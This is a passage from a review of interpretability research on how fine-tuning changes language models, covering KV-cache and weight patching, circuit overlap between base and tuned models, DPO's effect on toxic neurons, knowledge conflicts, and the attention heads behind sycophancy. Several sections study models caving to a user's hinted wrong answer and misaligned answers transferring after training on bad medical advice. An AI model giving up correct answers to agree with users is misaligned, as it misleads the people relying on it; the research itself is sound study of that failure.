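A model's computation can be divided by stage as well as by layer: the model first processes the prompt, then writes the answer. At each token, every attention head computes a key, which helps determine how much later tokens attend to that token, and a value, which contains the information copied to them. The model stores these vectors in the KV cache. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) use one model to process the prompt and another to write the answer from the first model's cache.

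In one study, researchers fine-tuned three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 narrow behaviours. The original models generally showed habits of response, such as always answering in German or refusing harmless requests, when they wrote from the fine-tuned models' key-value cache. The fine-tuned models mostly lost these habits when they wrote from the original models' cache. General dispositions such as flattery also transferred, though often only when the other model's cache covered the answer as well as the prompt. For example, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The original model did so 4.8% of the time when it used the fine-tuned model's cache for both prompt and answer, and never without that full cache.

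New skills transferred less. Extracting records as JSON and turning sentences into formal structures hardly transferred, and converting Georgian or Hungarian spelling into sounds transferred only partly. These skills depended mainly on using the fine-tuned weights while generating the answer. The split resembles the contrast between OpenMath2 and the chat models, but it is between parts of the text, whereas Zhou's is between layers.

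Much of the transferred habit was stored at a few tokens, especially those of the system prompt and the chat template. These tokens were identical in every training example, so training could store a habit there for later tokens to use. However, the result may depend on light training. All the original models were already instruction-tuned, and the fine-tuned models relied less on the cache when Loos and Eberle used higher learning rates or trained all the weights.

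Swapping stored states doesn't show where the model computed the information. A state swapped in at a middle layer contains everything that earlier layers added to it, so the middle layer may only have passed the information on. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by replacing weights and leaving the incoming state unchanged. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts, such as which actors had starred together in a nonexistent film, then used the fine-tuned weights only at chosen tokens.

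Using them at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all the new knowledge, while using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some cases, one of the two positions was enough. The fine-tuned model could add the fact to its representation of the name as it read the name, or retrieve the fact at the last token if that representation lacked it. This kind of redundancy could produce a negative interaction in Zhou's test.

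### Copying single heads and neurons

*Weight Patching* applies the same idea to individual components. It copies only the tuned weights of one attention head or MLP neuron into the base model and measures how much closer this brings the base model to following an instruction. For a head, it copies the query weights, which affect where the head attends, and the output weights, which affect what it writes to the residual stream. It leaves out the key and value weights because several heads often share them. For a neuron, it copies the weights that determine when the neuron is active and what it writes.

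It is hard to measure how well a model follows an instruction one token at a time, because an instruction such as "write everything in capital letters" applies to the whole response. The method therefore uses an internal target, a direction v that represents the instruction. To compute v, it runs the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averages the difference between the states at one chosen layer and position. Adding v to the base model's state makes that model follow the instruction more often.

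Let F be the similarity between a model's state at that point and v. The restoration score of component c is

E(c) = average of [F(base with c's tuned weights) − F(base)] / [F(tuned) − F(base)].

Suppose F is 0.20 in the base model and 0.60 in the tuned model. If copying one neuron raises F from 0.20 to 0.30, that neuron restores 0.10 of the 0.40 gap, so its score is 0.25.

The main experiments compare base and tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters on six formatting instructions. Copying weights from the tuned model into the base model identified mainly neurons in the shallow layers as important, while copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers. On the capital-letters instruction, disabling a few of the middle heads badly damaged the tuned model, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of the tuned behavior. The shallow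 neurons mattered in both tests.

The paper therefore proposes that shallow neurons start the signal that an instruction is present, middle-layer heads gather it and route it onward, and later neurons turn it into words. In support of this, the important heads attend more to the instruction than the same heads do in the base model, and the later neurons promote more recognisable groups of output words than the shallow ones, whose effects are more abstract. Copying only the top 5% of components recovered a substantial part of the tuned model's performance. The components were partly specific to each instruction, since the 2,000 neurons found for a given instruction usually helped most with that instruction.

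The proposed sequence is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The paper traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons that supply them, and on average about 35% of these neurons were also on its list of shallow sources. But both lists can use the same weight changes and the gradient of the same target, so the method itself produces some of the overlap. Testing every neuron exactly takes about 20 days for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the paper screens neurons with gradients. For that model, the gradient ranking shared only 49% of its top 1,000 neurons with the exact ranking. The six instructions were the ones for which the paper could find a reliable direction, so other instructions may work differently.

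The restoration score also has a limitation, which Zhou's test makes clear. Like Δ_B, it measures what a tuned part does when everything before it comes from the base model. A middle-layer head would therefore get a low score if its changes, however large, help only once the shallow neurons have changed too. Copying heads alone could have a weak effect because their weights barely matter, or because they matter only in combination with the tuned shallow neurons. Testing the same heads after copying the shallow neurons would separate the two explanations.

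Heads do seem easy to swap in at least one other setting. When Gupta and colleagues put the base weights of six heads into a tuned model, the model followed misleading hints about as often as before.

Transplants of larger parts of the network also point to the MLPs. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) moved weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals of harmful requests as attention weights did. Transplanting more blocks of layers sometimes reduced refusals, so the blocks' effects did not simply add up. In one pair of models, transplanting the second half of the network alone worked at least as well as transplanting the first half alone. In the other pair, which came from Llama, transplanting the second half alone restored almost no refusals. Each test used only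 30 prompts, but the contrast matches Zhou's finding that late changes can work alone in one descendant and not in another.

### A summary formed before the question

If early layers detect an instruction and later layers act on it, something must carry the instruction between them. In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) looked for it at the last token of the instruction. They used pairs of tasks with the same query, such as an adjective that the model should turn into either its comparative or its antonym. The instruction always came first, so at its final full stop the model had read the whole instruction but none of the query. Any summary of the instruction there must therefore have formed before the model read the query.

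One paper tested whether models form a compact summary of an instruction, which it calls an instruction vector, before they process the query. The model was given only the query, preceded by a filler token whose state was replaced with the state from the instruction's final token. This raised the rank of the correct answer in the base, SFT and DPO versions of OLMo 2, so all three form such a summary.

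In one task, the model was asked whether an animal can fly, then told in a second sentence to print "yes" or "no". More of the traced routes to the correct answer started at the first full stop than at the second. The model had apparently formed a usable summary as soon as the main request was complete.

The summaries also seem simple at first. A linear classifier, which separates groups with flat boundaries, identified the instruction's task from the summary more than 98% of the time. It worked about as well in the base models, so tuning did not create the separation. If a summary were just a direction representing a task, its parts should have separate effects that add up.

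They don't. Inserting the summary at two layers together often improved the answer by more than the sum of the two single insertions. On the flying task, for example, layers 3 and 7 had a large effect together and much smaller effects alone. Writing f for the improvement, the paper finds that

f(layers i and j) > f(layer i) + f(layer j),

and calls this superadditivity. It has the same form as a positive C, which is also the amount by which two changes together exceed the sum of their separate effects. A researcher who tests one layer at a time would underestimate both layers.

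The paper scores an answer as one divided by its rank, which could explain part of the effect. Moving the correct word from rank 100 to rank 10 adds 0.09 to this score, while moving it from rank 10 to rank 1 adds 0.9, so two equal steps could look superadditive for that reason alone. The paper reports the same pattern in the answer's logit, which does not have this problem. The pattern could also arise because the words of the query take information from the summary at many layers. A summary inserted once may fade because the rest of the instruction is no longer there to sustain it, and a second insertion would refresh it. That would be an interaction between layers, but not evidence of an unusual kind of representation.

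Because tests of single parts can mislead here, Bigoulaeva and colleagues traced routes from the instruction to the answer without changing the model. They treated each MLP as a fixed linear map for the given input, followed the strongest attention links, and kept the routes that favoured the correct answer. The routes for different instructions passed through nearly the same heads in the first layers but different heads in later layers. They conclude that a shared mechanism builds the summary, which then selects the circuit that carries out the task.

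The tracing follows only the strongest one or two links from each token and covers only models with 1 billion parameters, so it gives a rough picture of the later circuits. The checkpoint mismatch in OLMo 2 1B may also make the comparison between base and tuned models at that size less reliable. The paper states that base models form the same summaries but that instruction tuning is indispensable for making those summaries select circuits. The tuning claim is stronger than the evidence, because inserting the summary helped base models too.

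In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors, which are built from the outputs of important attention heads and make a model perform a task when added to its residual stream. Vectors from written instructions differed from vectors from worked examples of the same task, so a model does not form one common representation of a task for every kind of prompt. Instruction vectors from a tuned model steered its base version better than the base model's own instruction vectors did. The base model's layers could therefore already act on a good representation of an instruction, and for these tasks, tuning seems to have improved the representation they receive.

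## Whether tuning builds new circuits or reweights old ones

If a base model can already act on a good representation of an instruction, it may contain most of the mechanisms that its tuned version uses. To check this, researchers look for the circuit behind one behaviour in each model and compare the two. In a circuit diagram, each attention head or MLP is a node, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream.

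### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a model reads "The apple is in Box F" and later has to complete "Box F contains the". In the base model, one attention head locates the right box and another copies the object. After tuning, the model answers more accurately, and several kinds of internal change could explain the improvement.

| Outcome | What changes | What a test should find |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | The same heads do the same jobs more strongly or weakly | The base model's circuit, run alone in the tuned model, accounts for most of its performance |
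| Changed connections | The copying head gets the location from a different head | The same heads matter, but cutting the old connection does little harm |
| New circuit | Heads with no part in the task before now perform it | The tuned model works without the old heads and fails without the new ones |
| Bypass | The old components are intact but rarely receive the input that activates them | Restoring that input brings back the old behaviour |

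Changed connections and new circuits are both forms of rewiring. Tuning can produce several of these outcomes in one model, for example by strengthening old heads and adding a few new ones.

### How researchers find and compare circuits

The direct way to find a circuit is to remove one edge at a time and measure the effect on the model's output. An earlier method, *Automated Circuit Discovery*, does this, but *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) points out that it takes two runs of the model per edge. Even a model with 3 billion parameters can have over 100,000 edges.

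Most studies therefore estimate the damage as Li and colleagues did, by multiplying the change in each edge's signal between two prompts by the gradient of the output score. This method estimates every edge at once but assumes that the output responds in proportion to the change. A common refinement, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. Researchers take the top-scoring edges as the circuit, then check its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when only the circuit works normally.

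To compare two circuits, most studies use the Jaccard similarity, the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose the five most important heads, written as layer and head number, are 14.2, 15.7, 18.1, 20.4 and 21.9 in the base model and 14.2, 15.7, 18.1, 21.9 and 23.0 in the tuned one. The lists share four heads out of six in total, so J is 4/6, or 0.67. Because the lists are short, one more differing head would lower J to 3/7, or 0.43. J also ignores how strong the heads are, so it would be 1 even if tuning made every head twice as strong. A head that slipped from fifth place to sixth, however, would count as lost.

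### Entity tracking: the old heads, and more of them

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) used the box task with seven boxes to compare LLaMA-7B with three models tuned from it: Vicuna, trained on conversations, and Goat and FLoat, both trained on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, while FLoat's updated all the weights.

The researchers found a circuit of 72 attention heads in LLaMA. One group of heads gathers information about the text describing each box. A second group uses it to compute the position of the right object, a third passes that position to the end of the prompt, and a fourth attends to the position and retrieves the object. The researchers then ran the same 72 heads in each tuned model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average and leaving the MLPs in place.

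| Model | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with LLaMA's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 1% or less. In Goat, the original 72 heads did better than the whole base model, so tuning had made the existing circuit more effective. The remaining nine points depended on other heads. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit again in Goat and FLoat, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the original ones, so arithmetic training had also brought more heads into the existing mechanism.

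To locate the improvement, researchers patched the outputs of attention heads from the arithmetic-tuned models into LLaMA. Patching the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA to the tuned models' accuracy. But these heads act last, so their outputs also reflect any earlier improvement. Patching the heads that pass on the position also helped substantially, which suggests that some of the gain arose before the final step.

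The experiment provides less evidence about instruction tuning than about training on arithmetic. Of the three models, only Vicuna was tuned to follow instructions, and its accuracy rose by one point, so there was hardly any improvement to explain.

Later work also found that instruction-tuned models still use heads from the base model. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how models learn an arbitrary labelling rule from examples, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones. The base model's heads still retrieved the labels after instruction tuning. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that represent a task in words. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma, these heads largely overlapped between the base and tuned versions, but the tuned versions had more of them for most tasks.

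Tuning can strengthen some heads more than others. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found that heads that carry a user's stated opinion became stronger after tuning, while heads that retrieve the answer barely changed. The type of training may also matter. Zhang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, found that online reinforcement learning made activations more intense and less concentrated in a few edges, while DPO had weaker or inconsistent effects.

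### Toxicity: a bypass that explains only part of the effect

Preference training often has to suppress something the base model does. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined how DPO makes GPT-2 medium less toxic. They focused on neurons in the MLPs. If x is the state entering the MLP, a neuron adds

σ(k · x) · v

to the residual stream. The key vector k determines which states activate the neuron, and the value vector v determines what it writes. The researchers found a toxicity direction by training a classifier on the model's states, then picked out the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to that direction. Many of them promoted insults or obscenities.

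Direct preference optimization (DPO) on 24,576 pairs of harmless and toxic continuations lowered GPT-2's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The weights of the neurons that promote toxic text barely changed (the cosine similarity between old and new weights was above 0.99), but the state reaching those neurons shifted. The dot product of a neuron's input x and its key vector k determines how much of its value vector v it writes. If k = (1, 0) and x = (3, 1), the product is 3. If earlier layers shift x to (0.5, 1), the product falls to 0.5 and the neuron writes much less, although k and v are the same. In GPT-2, this shift was the sum of tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers.

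Lee and colleagues call this a bypass. When they made a few of the toxic neurons more sensitive to their input, the toxicity returned, so the mechanism from before tuning still worked. However, this does not prove that DPO reduced toxicity mainly by lowering those neurons' activation.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested whether DPO works mainly by bypassing toxic neurons. In each pre-DPO model, they set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their average post-DPO activations. If bypassing were the main mechanism, this should have produced most of DPO's reduction in toxicity. It produced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

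Most of the effect came from slight shifts in activation across the rest of the MLP neurons. Neurons whose value vectors point toward toxicity tended to become less active, while those pointing away from it tended to become more active. Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups, based on whether they point toward or away from toxicity and whether their activation was positive or negative before DPO. Patching all four groups produced 85% to 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model.

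The close match is less surprising given that the four groups contain more than half of all the MLP neurons. The researchers had also selected only neurons that contributed less to toxicity after DPO, leaving out those that contributed more. Still, the result shows that the change was widespread. The original finding that toxic neurons survive DPO holds, but in the larger models, bypassing those neurons accounts for only a small part of DPO's effect. The rest looks more like small changes in weighting across the network.

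Whether tuning builds new circuits or reweights old ones, the model keeps the features that separate toxic from harmless text. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a method aimed at removing them. Like DPO, the method changes how likely the model is to produce each continuation, but it also trains the internal state at every token so that a classifier cannot tell the toxic continuation from the harmless one.

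### Arithmetic: stable heads, shifting connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* that earlier work was biased toward finding old circuits because it studied tasks the models could already do, for which they already had circuits to strengthen. They therefore chose problems that their base models mostly got wrong. For example, fine-tuning raised Pythia-1.4B's accuracy on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300 from 18% to about 80%.

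One study extracted a circuit at each of ten training checkpoints, keeping the top 5% of edges each time. Between consecutive checkpoints, the proportion of edges that changed was two to three times the proportion of nodes that changed, and most of the edge changes were in the middle layers. The study concludes that fine-tuning forms new circuits mainly by reconnecting existing components.

Part of the difference between nodes and edges comes from the method. A node has many edges and stays in the circuit as long as one of them is in the top 5%, so edges will look less stable than nodes even if the changes are random. The measure also adds up the changes between successive checkpoints, so an edge that drops out and later returns counts twice.

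A second experiment gives better evidence that the edge changes matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again with LoRA, giving more trainable parameters to the five layers where the most edges had changed. Accuracy on the same task was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they gave the extra parameters to five random layers. The edge changes could therefore at least be used to find layers where training was useful.

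The comparison with the base model is harder to interpret because the circuit found before training produces mostly wrong answers. If many of its heads reappear after training, they may be doing arithmetic in both models, or they may be doing something more general that any attempt at the problem requires, such as reading the digits.

### Knowledge conflicts: which source the model follows

These cases involve narrow training or DPO on its own. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared released base and instruction-tuned models on a behaviour that instruction tuning changes a great deal. They gave models a false statement and measured whether they followed it or relied on what they had learned in pretraining. One prompt reads "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball. Lionel Messi plays the sport of". A model continues with "basketball" if it follows the prompt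 and "football" if it relies on memory.

The study used three pairs of models and 764 prompts (870 for Gemma) about athletes, official languages, company headquarters and capital cities. It also presented each falsehood in a longer passage with invented supporting evidence, such as that Messi had been drafted into the NBA. The table shows how often the models followed the false statement and how much the base and tuned circuits overlapped on the short prompts.

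| Model | Short statement, base → tuned | Coherent passage, base → tuned | Head overlap | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% → 26.3% | 98.3% → 95.4% | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% → 22.0% | 100% → 87.8% | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% → 36.9% | 99.7% → 99.2% | 0.82 | 0.54 |

Tuning made the models far more likely to reject a bare false statement. But a coherent passage persuaded the tuned models nearly as often as the base models, with Qwen showing the largest difference. Pandere and colleagues interpret these results as scepticism toward unsupported claims and warn that it offers little protection against well-written misinformation.

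The prompts allow other explanations. The coherent passages differ from the short prompts in more than evidence, because they repeat the false word three to five times and end with a question and the start of an answer. The short prompt states a sentence and then begins it again, and a base model may finish it with the same word because repeated text usually continues the same way. The tuned models also received all the prompts without their chat template. The drop in following short statements is large and consistent, but it may partly reflect a weaker tendency to copy.

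To find the circuits, the researchers estimated how a small change in each head's output would affect the logit of the false answer minus the logit of the remembered answer. Context heads favour the false answer, and memory heads favour the remembered one. Most of the top heads were in the upper half of the network both before and after tuning. Only two or three heads per model pair switched from one type to the other.

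The study calls reweighting "gating" and fixed its decision rule in advance. High head overlap (above 0.6) with a large change in behaviour counts as gating, and low head overlap (below 0.3) counts as rewiring. Edge overlap determines only the type of gating. By this rule, Llama shows strict gating, while Qwen and Gemma show gating with an unclear change in connections.

The researchers then amplified the five strongest heads of each kind, replaced their outputs with averages, or set those outputs to zero. The answers moved in the predicted direction in all 36 tests (three interventions on two kinds of heads in six models). Replacing the context heads' outputs with averages lowered the rate at which models followed the false statement by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 in the tuned ones. Intervening on random heads from the same layers had almost no effect on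 average.

The drops are smaller in the tuned models mostly because those models started from lower rates. As a share of the starting rate, the drop was 46% in base Llama and 38% in tuned Llama, 64% and 55% in Qwen, and 95% and 92% in Gemma. When a tuned model follows a false statement, it depends on its context heads about as much as the base model does.

### How strong the case for reweighting is

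Qwen's overlap of 0.60 is right on the threshold, and one more mismatch would have put it below. The figure is the average for two lists of ten heads. Eight of the ten context heads appear in both models, an overlap of 0.67, and seven of the ten memory heads do, an overlap of 0.54. Under another ranking in the same study, Qwen's overlap is 0.82 for the top ten heads and 0.54 for the top twenty.

The edge results also depend on the cut-off. With the top ten edges, all three pairs score 0.67, which counts as high, but with the top thousand they score between 0.35 and 0.47, and none counts as high. The study shows that all these overlaps are far above chance, but two models with the same ancestor would be expected to share more heads than chance predicts, so a more useful baseline is how much the circuit varies within one model.

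Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, provide such a baseline for a different behaviour. They traced how an irrelevant number in a prompt can pull a model's numerical estimate toward it, using low and high numbers in base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The circuit edges for low and high numbers had a Jaccard similarity of 0.49 to 0.55 within a single model, compared with 0.47 to 0.49 between base and tuned models. By this measure, tuning changed the circuit only slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one.

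But circuits with similar overlap were not always interchangeable. In base Qwen, the model's own top 5% of edges recovered 92% of a low number's effect, while tuned Qwen's top 5%, used in the base model, recovered only 29%. In tuned Llama, the model's own edges recovered 41% and the base model's 17%. Circuits for high numbers often transferred well, as did larger circuits. A third of the edges can evidently matter a lot, so Pandere and colleagues may be too optimistic in expecting tools that steer or prune a base model's heads to work in its tuned version.

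A short list of heads is also a poor summary of a circuit in which many heads each contribute a little. Gao and Gao found about ninety heads that read labels from the examples, none of which contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer. Disabling six of the heads that prepare those labels did no more harm than disabling six random heads from the same layers. In such a circuit, the top ten heads could stay the same while most of the others changed. Comparing heads also leaves out the MLPs, where some of the larger effects of tuning appeared in Zhou's exchanges and in the transplants by Zong and colleagues.

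The knowledge-conflict study shows that similar heads are active before and after tuning, but not that changes in those heads cause the change in behaviour. If tuned models resisted falsehoods because their memory heads had become stronger, disabling those heads should undo much of the resistance. In tuned Llama, disabling the top five raised the rate of following the false statement by 4 points, although tuning had lowered it by 41. The corresponding figures are 15 and 43 for Qwen, and 25 and 50 for Gemma. Other memory heads may account for the remaining resistance, or the cause may lie in MLPs or earlier layers.

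The study's measure of each head's role can't settle this. It is

S = (c − m) / (|c| + |m|),

where c is the head's pull toward the answer in the prompt and m its pull toward the remembered one. A head with pulls of 2 and 1 has the same score as a head with pulls of 4 and 2, so S does not register strength. Its average barely moved, and in one of the three model pairs it moved slightly toward the prompt. The evidence that the old heads survive is good. The claim that reweighting them produced the new behaviour is plausible but mostly untested. Patching heads between the base and tuned models, as in the entity-tracking study, would test it, and Pandere and colleagues leave that to future work.

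### What a new circuit would look like

The choice of task affects all of these results. Base LLaMA already solved two thirds of the box problems, and base models already select between information in the prompt and information stored in their weights. For tasks like these, the base model already has a circuit to find. The obvious way to look for new circuits is to study a skill that the base model lacks.

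*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) reports new attention heads in the circuits of models trained to reason at length. It calls a head "emergent" if it is in the tuned model's circuit but not the base model's. In Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the tuned circuit kept about two thirds of the base circuit's heads and all its MLPs, and included many emergent heads. SFT on worked solutions also added heads steadily, and most of them stayed in the circuit until the end of training. Reinforcement learning added only a few, which entered and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated.

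A head can be emergent in this sense without being new, since it may have done the same job in the base model but fallen just short of the cut-off. Park and colleagues also traced what favours different openings in each model, such as "To determine" in the base model and "Okay, so I have this problem" in the reasoning model. The circuits might therefore contain different heads because the wording differs.

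Disabling the emergent heads gave mixed results. In the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics competition, fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it rose from 40.0% to 53.3%. In a model trained with SFT, disabling about ten emergent heads reduced many scores nearly to zero. But disabling heads from a trivia circuit had reduced every score to zero in the smaller distilled model, so the near-zero scores may reflect general damage rather than the loss of a reasoning skill.

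Better evidence for a new circuit would start with a task that the base model fails in every reasonable format, including with worked examples in the prompt. In the tuned model, the proposed new attention heads should be necessary for that task but matter little for others, and disabling equally active heads elsewhere should hurt performance on it less. The base model's versions of those heads should fail even when given activations from the tuned model's earlier layers. If they succeed, the base model already had the mechanism and lacked only the right input. Researchers should find the same heads when they repeat the search on new examples, and the base and tuned circuits should differ more than the results of two searches in one model.

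None of these studies meets all of those conditions. The invented codes in Zhou's controlled experiment would make a good test, because the base models could not have had a circuit for reading them. Comparing the circuits of models trained on the codes with those of models trained on ordinary requests could show whether training built a new route for the codes or connected them to the route the base model already used for requests in plain words.

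## How each training stage changes the heads that follow a suggested answer

A language model may answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong option when the user adds "I think the answer is B." This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. The behaviour is convenient for comparing circuits because the model can answer the question on its own and the switch shows up in a single token. Most circuit studies compare a base model with one tuned version, but in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta and colleagues followed the attention heads behind this behaviour through the public checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 to see what each stage of post-training changed.

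### Readers and writers

Each question in the test comes with and without a hint toward a wrong option. The hint is the user's suggestion, a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or an example that gives the same question a wrong answer. The caving rate is how often the model switches to the hinted option on questions it answers correctly without the hint. Susceptibility is how much the hint raises that option's probability. If a hint toward B raises its probability from 0.10 to 0.35, susceptibility is 0.25, even if the model still answers D.

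Gupta and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by replacing each head's last-token output with its output from the version without the hint, then counting how many switched answers returned to the correct option. A reader is a head whose strongest attention usually falls on the letter of the hinted option. A writer is a head that mostly attends elsewhere but restores many correct answers when patched in this way.

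Patching the eight most effective heads together reversed 92% of the switches in tuned Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B, across all four kinds of hint. Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%. In two of the models, heads chosen using only three kinds of hint still reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth, so the models mostly use the same heads for all four kinds. In Qwen2.5-14B, the top eight heads reversed only 44%, which suggests that more heads contribute to switching in that model.

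The evidence is stronger for the writer heads than for the reader heads. The hinted letter also appears among the answer options, so a head may attend to it because the model is about to output it. In several tests on Llama models, patching only the reader heads reversed at most 4% of the switches.

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3 8B, the predecessor of Llama 3.1. The head that mattered most was head 24 of layer 17, which is also the main writer in Llama 3.1. This head copies whichever answer option it attends to. Heads in earlier layers read the persuasive words in a prompt and alter the internal states of the options, which redirects head 24's attention to a wrong option. Restoring only head 24's attention pattern from a prompt without persuasion raised the correct option's probability by 42 percentage points, and restoring the head's whole output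 raised it by 47.

The main writer therefore seems to be a general answer-selecting head that hints can redirect, not one specifically for agreeing with users. Consistent with this, when Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma-2-2B's attention to the hint to a tenth of its normal strength, they removed 75% of the caving that wrong hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints had added. The circuit matters less outside multiple choice. On open trivia questions, patching it reversed 16% of Gemma-2-2B's switches and 7% of Llama's, and patching random heads in Llama reversed almost as many.

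### Why comparisons in chat format mislead

Tuning often appears to create the behaviour when both the untuned and tuned models receive the questions in a chat template. Gupta and colleagues compared six pairs of models in chat format and in plain text. For each format, they used only questions that both models in a pair answered correctly without the hint. The table gives the caving rates.

| Model | Plain text, base → tuned | Chat format, base → tuned |
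|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 69.9% → 62.4% | 0% → 62.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.5% → 25.1% | 2.0% → 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% → 58.4% | 0% → 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.8% → 19.3% | 45.9% → 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.8% → 7.8% | 20.5% → 14.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% → 43.0% | 19.4% → 77.4% |

In chat format, four of the tuned models give in to the suggested answer more often than their base models. In plain text, only OLMo 2 gives in more often after tuning, and tuning significantly lowers the rate in Gemma-2-9B, Llama and both Qwen models. The OLMo 2 increase is uncertain because it is significant when the researchers read the answer from the letters' logits (p = 0.04), but not when they score the generated text (p = 0.21).

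The caving rate leaves out questions that a model gets wrong, so wrong answers alone don't explain the very low rates in chat format. The four base models that struggle with this format answered only 11% to 16% of the questions correctly without hints, which is no better than guessing. Their few correct answers may have been mostly luck, and a model that picks a letter without using the question probably doesn't use the hint either.

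In an earlier paper, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, the same team and two more co-authors (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had instead inferred that alignment tuning largely shapes the behaviour. They gave base and tuned models identical prompts and counted 11 switches in base Llama 3.1 8B and about 5,950 in the tuned version. The later plain-text results suggest that much of this difference came from the prompt format. Base Qwen2.5-7B was an exception in the earlier study too, switching more often than its tuned version. Its developers had used instruction-tuned models to filter and generate some of its pretraining data, so it may already have been trained on this kind of exchange.

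In that earlier paper, hints overturned 5.3% of known answers in the OLMo 2 7B base model and 57.7% after SFT. The format also makes this stage-by-stage result harder to interpret, because the increase may largely reflect the base model learning to answer questions in a chat template at all.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that the template makes little difference if the assistant's turn already begins with "Answer:". They tested 13 checkpoints from five training series, and every base model moved toward a suggested answer with or without the template. In the other experiments, base models may therefore have struggled more with starting an answer in an unfamiliar format than with using the hint.

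Yao and colleagues also point out that caving rates depend on both the model's lead and the suggestion's push. The lead is the log-probability of the model's own answer minus that of the suggested one, and the push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces this lead. The answer can switch to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model has a lead of 2 logits and its tuned version has a lead of 6. If a suggestion reduces these leads by 3 and 4 logits respectively, only the base model switches, although the suggestion affects the tuned model more.

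Post-training increased the typical lead by a factor of about two to twenty, depending on the model and the test, without reducing the push. So the lower plain-text caving rates in the table do not show that tuned models give hints less weight. The base models already ranked sources by credibility. For example, a professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger who is usually wrong. Each base model and its released version were tested on ten such comparisons in each of four datasets, and they agreed on which source had more influence in 196 of 200 cases.

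### Bringing the behaviour out in chat format

A tuned model gives the hinted answer about as often when six of these heads use the base model's weights, so tuning must mostly change something else, perhaps the signals that reach the heads. Gupta and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make base Llama 3.1 8B give the hinted answer in chat format. They mostly used questions on which a tuned model gives the hinted answer. For these questions, the base model gave it on about 20% of all hinted prompts.

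Fine-tuning the base model with LoRA for 50 steps on 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint, raised caving to between 86% and 94% in three runs. Even 200 examples about code raised it to between 81% and 91%. The Tülu 3 SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, caves on 80% of the same questions. Patching the eight heads from Meta's tuned Llama reversed 54% to 73% of the switches in the models tuned on general examples and 37% to 58% in the models tuned on code, so the new caving used many of the same heads.

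Prompting alone had part of this effect. Eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question raised the base model's caving from 22% to 69%. On a broader set of questions not selected for caving, the effect was much smaller, with susceptibility rising from 0.06 to 0.14, compared with 0.47 for the SFT model. The same text without the user and assistant roles gave 0.04, so the roles seem to matter, but the experiment does not show whether they are enough on their own. When the dialogue instead had a user stating false facts, the base model almost never gave either the correct or the hinted answer.

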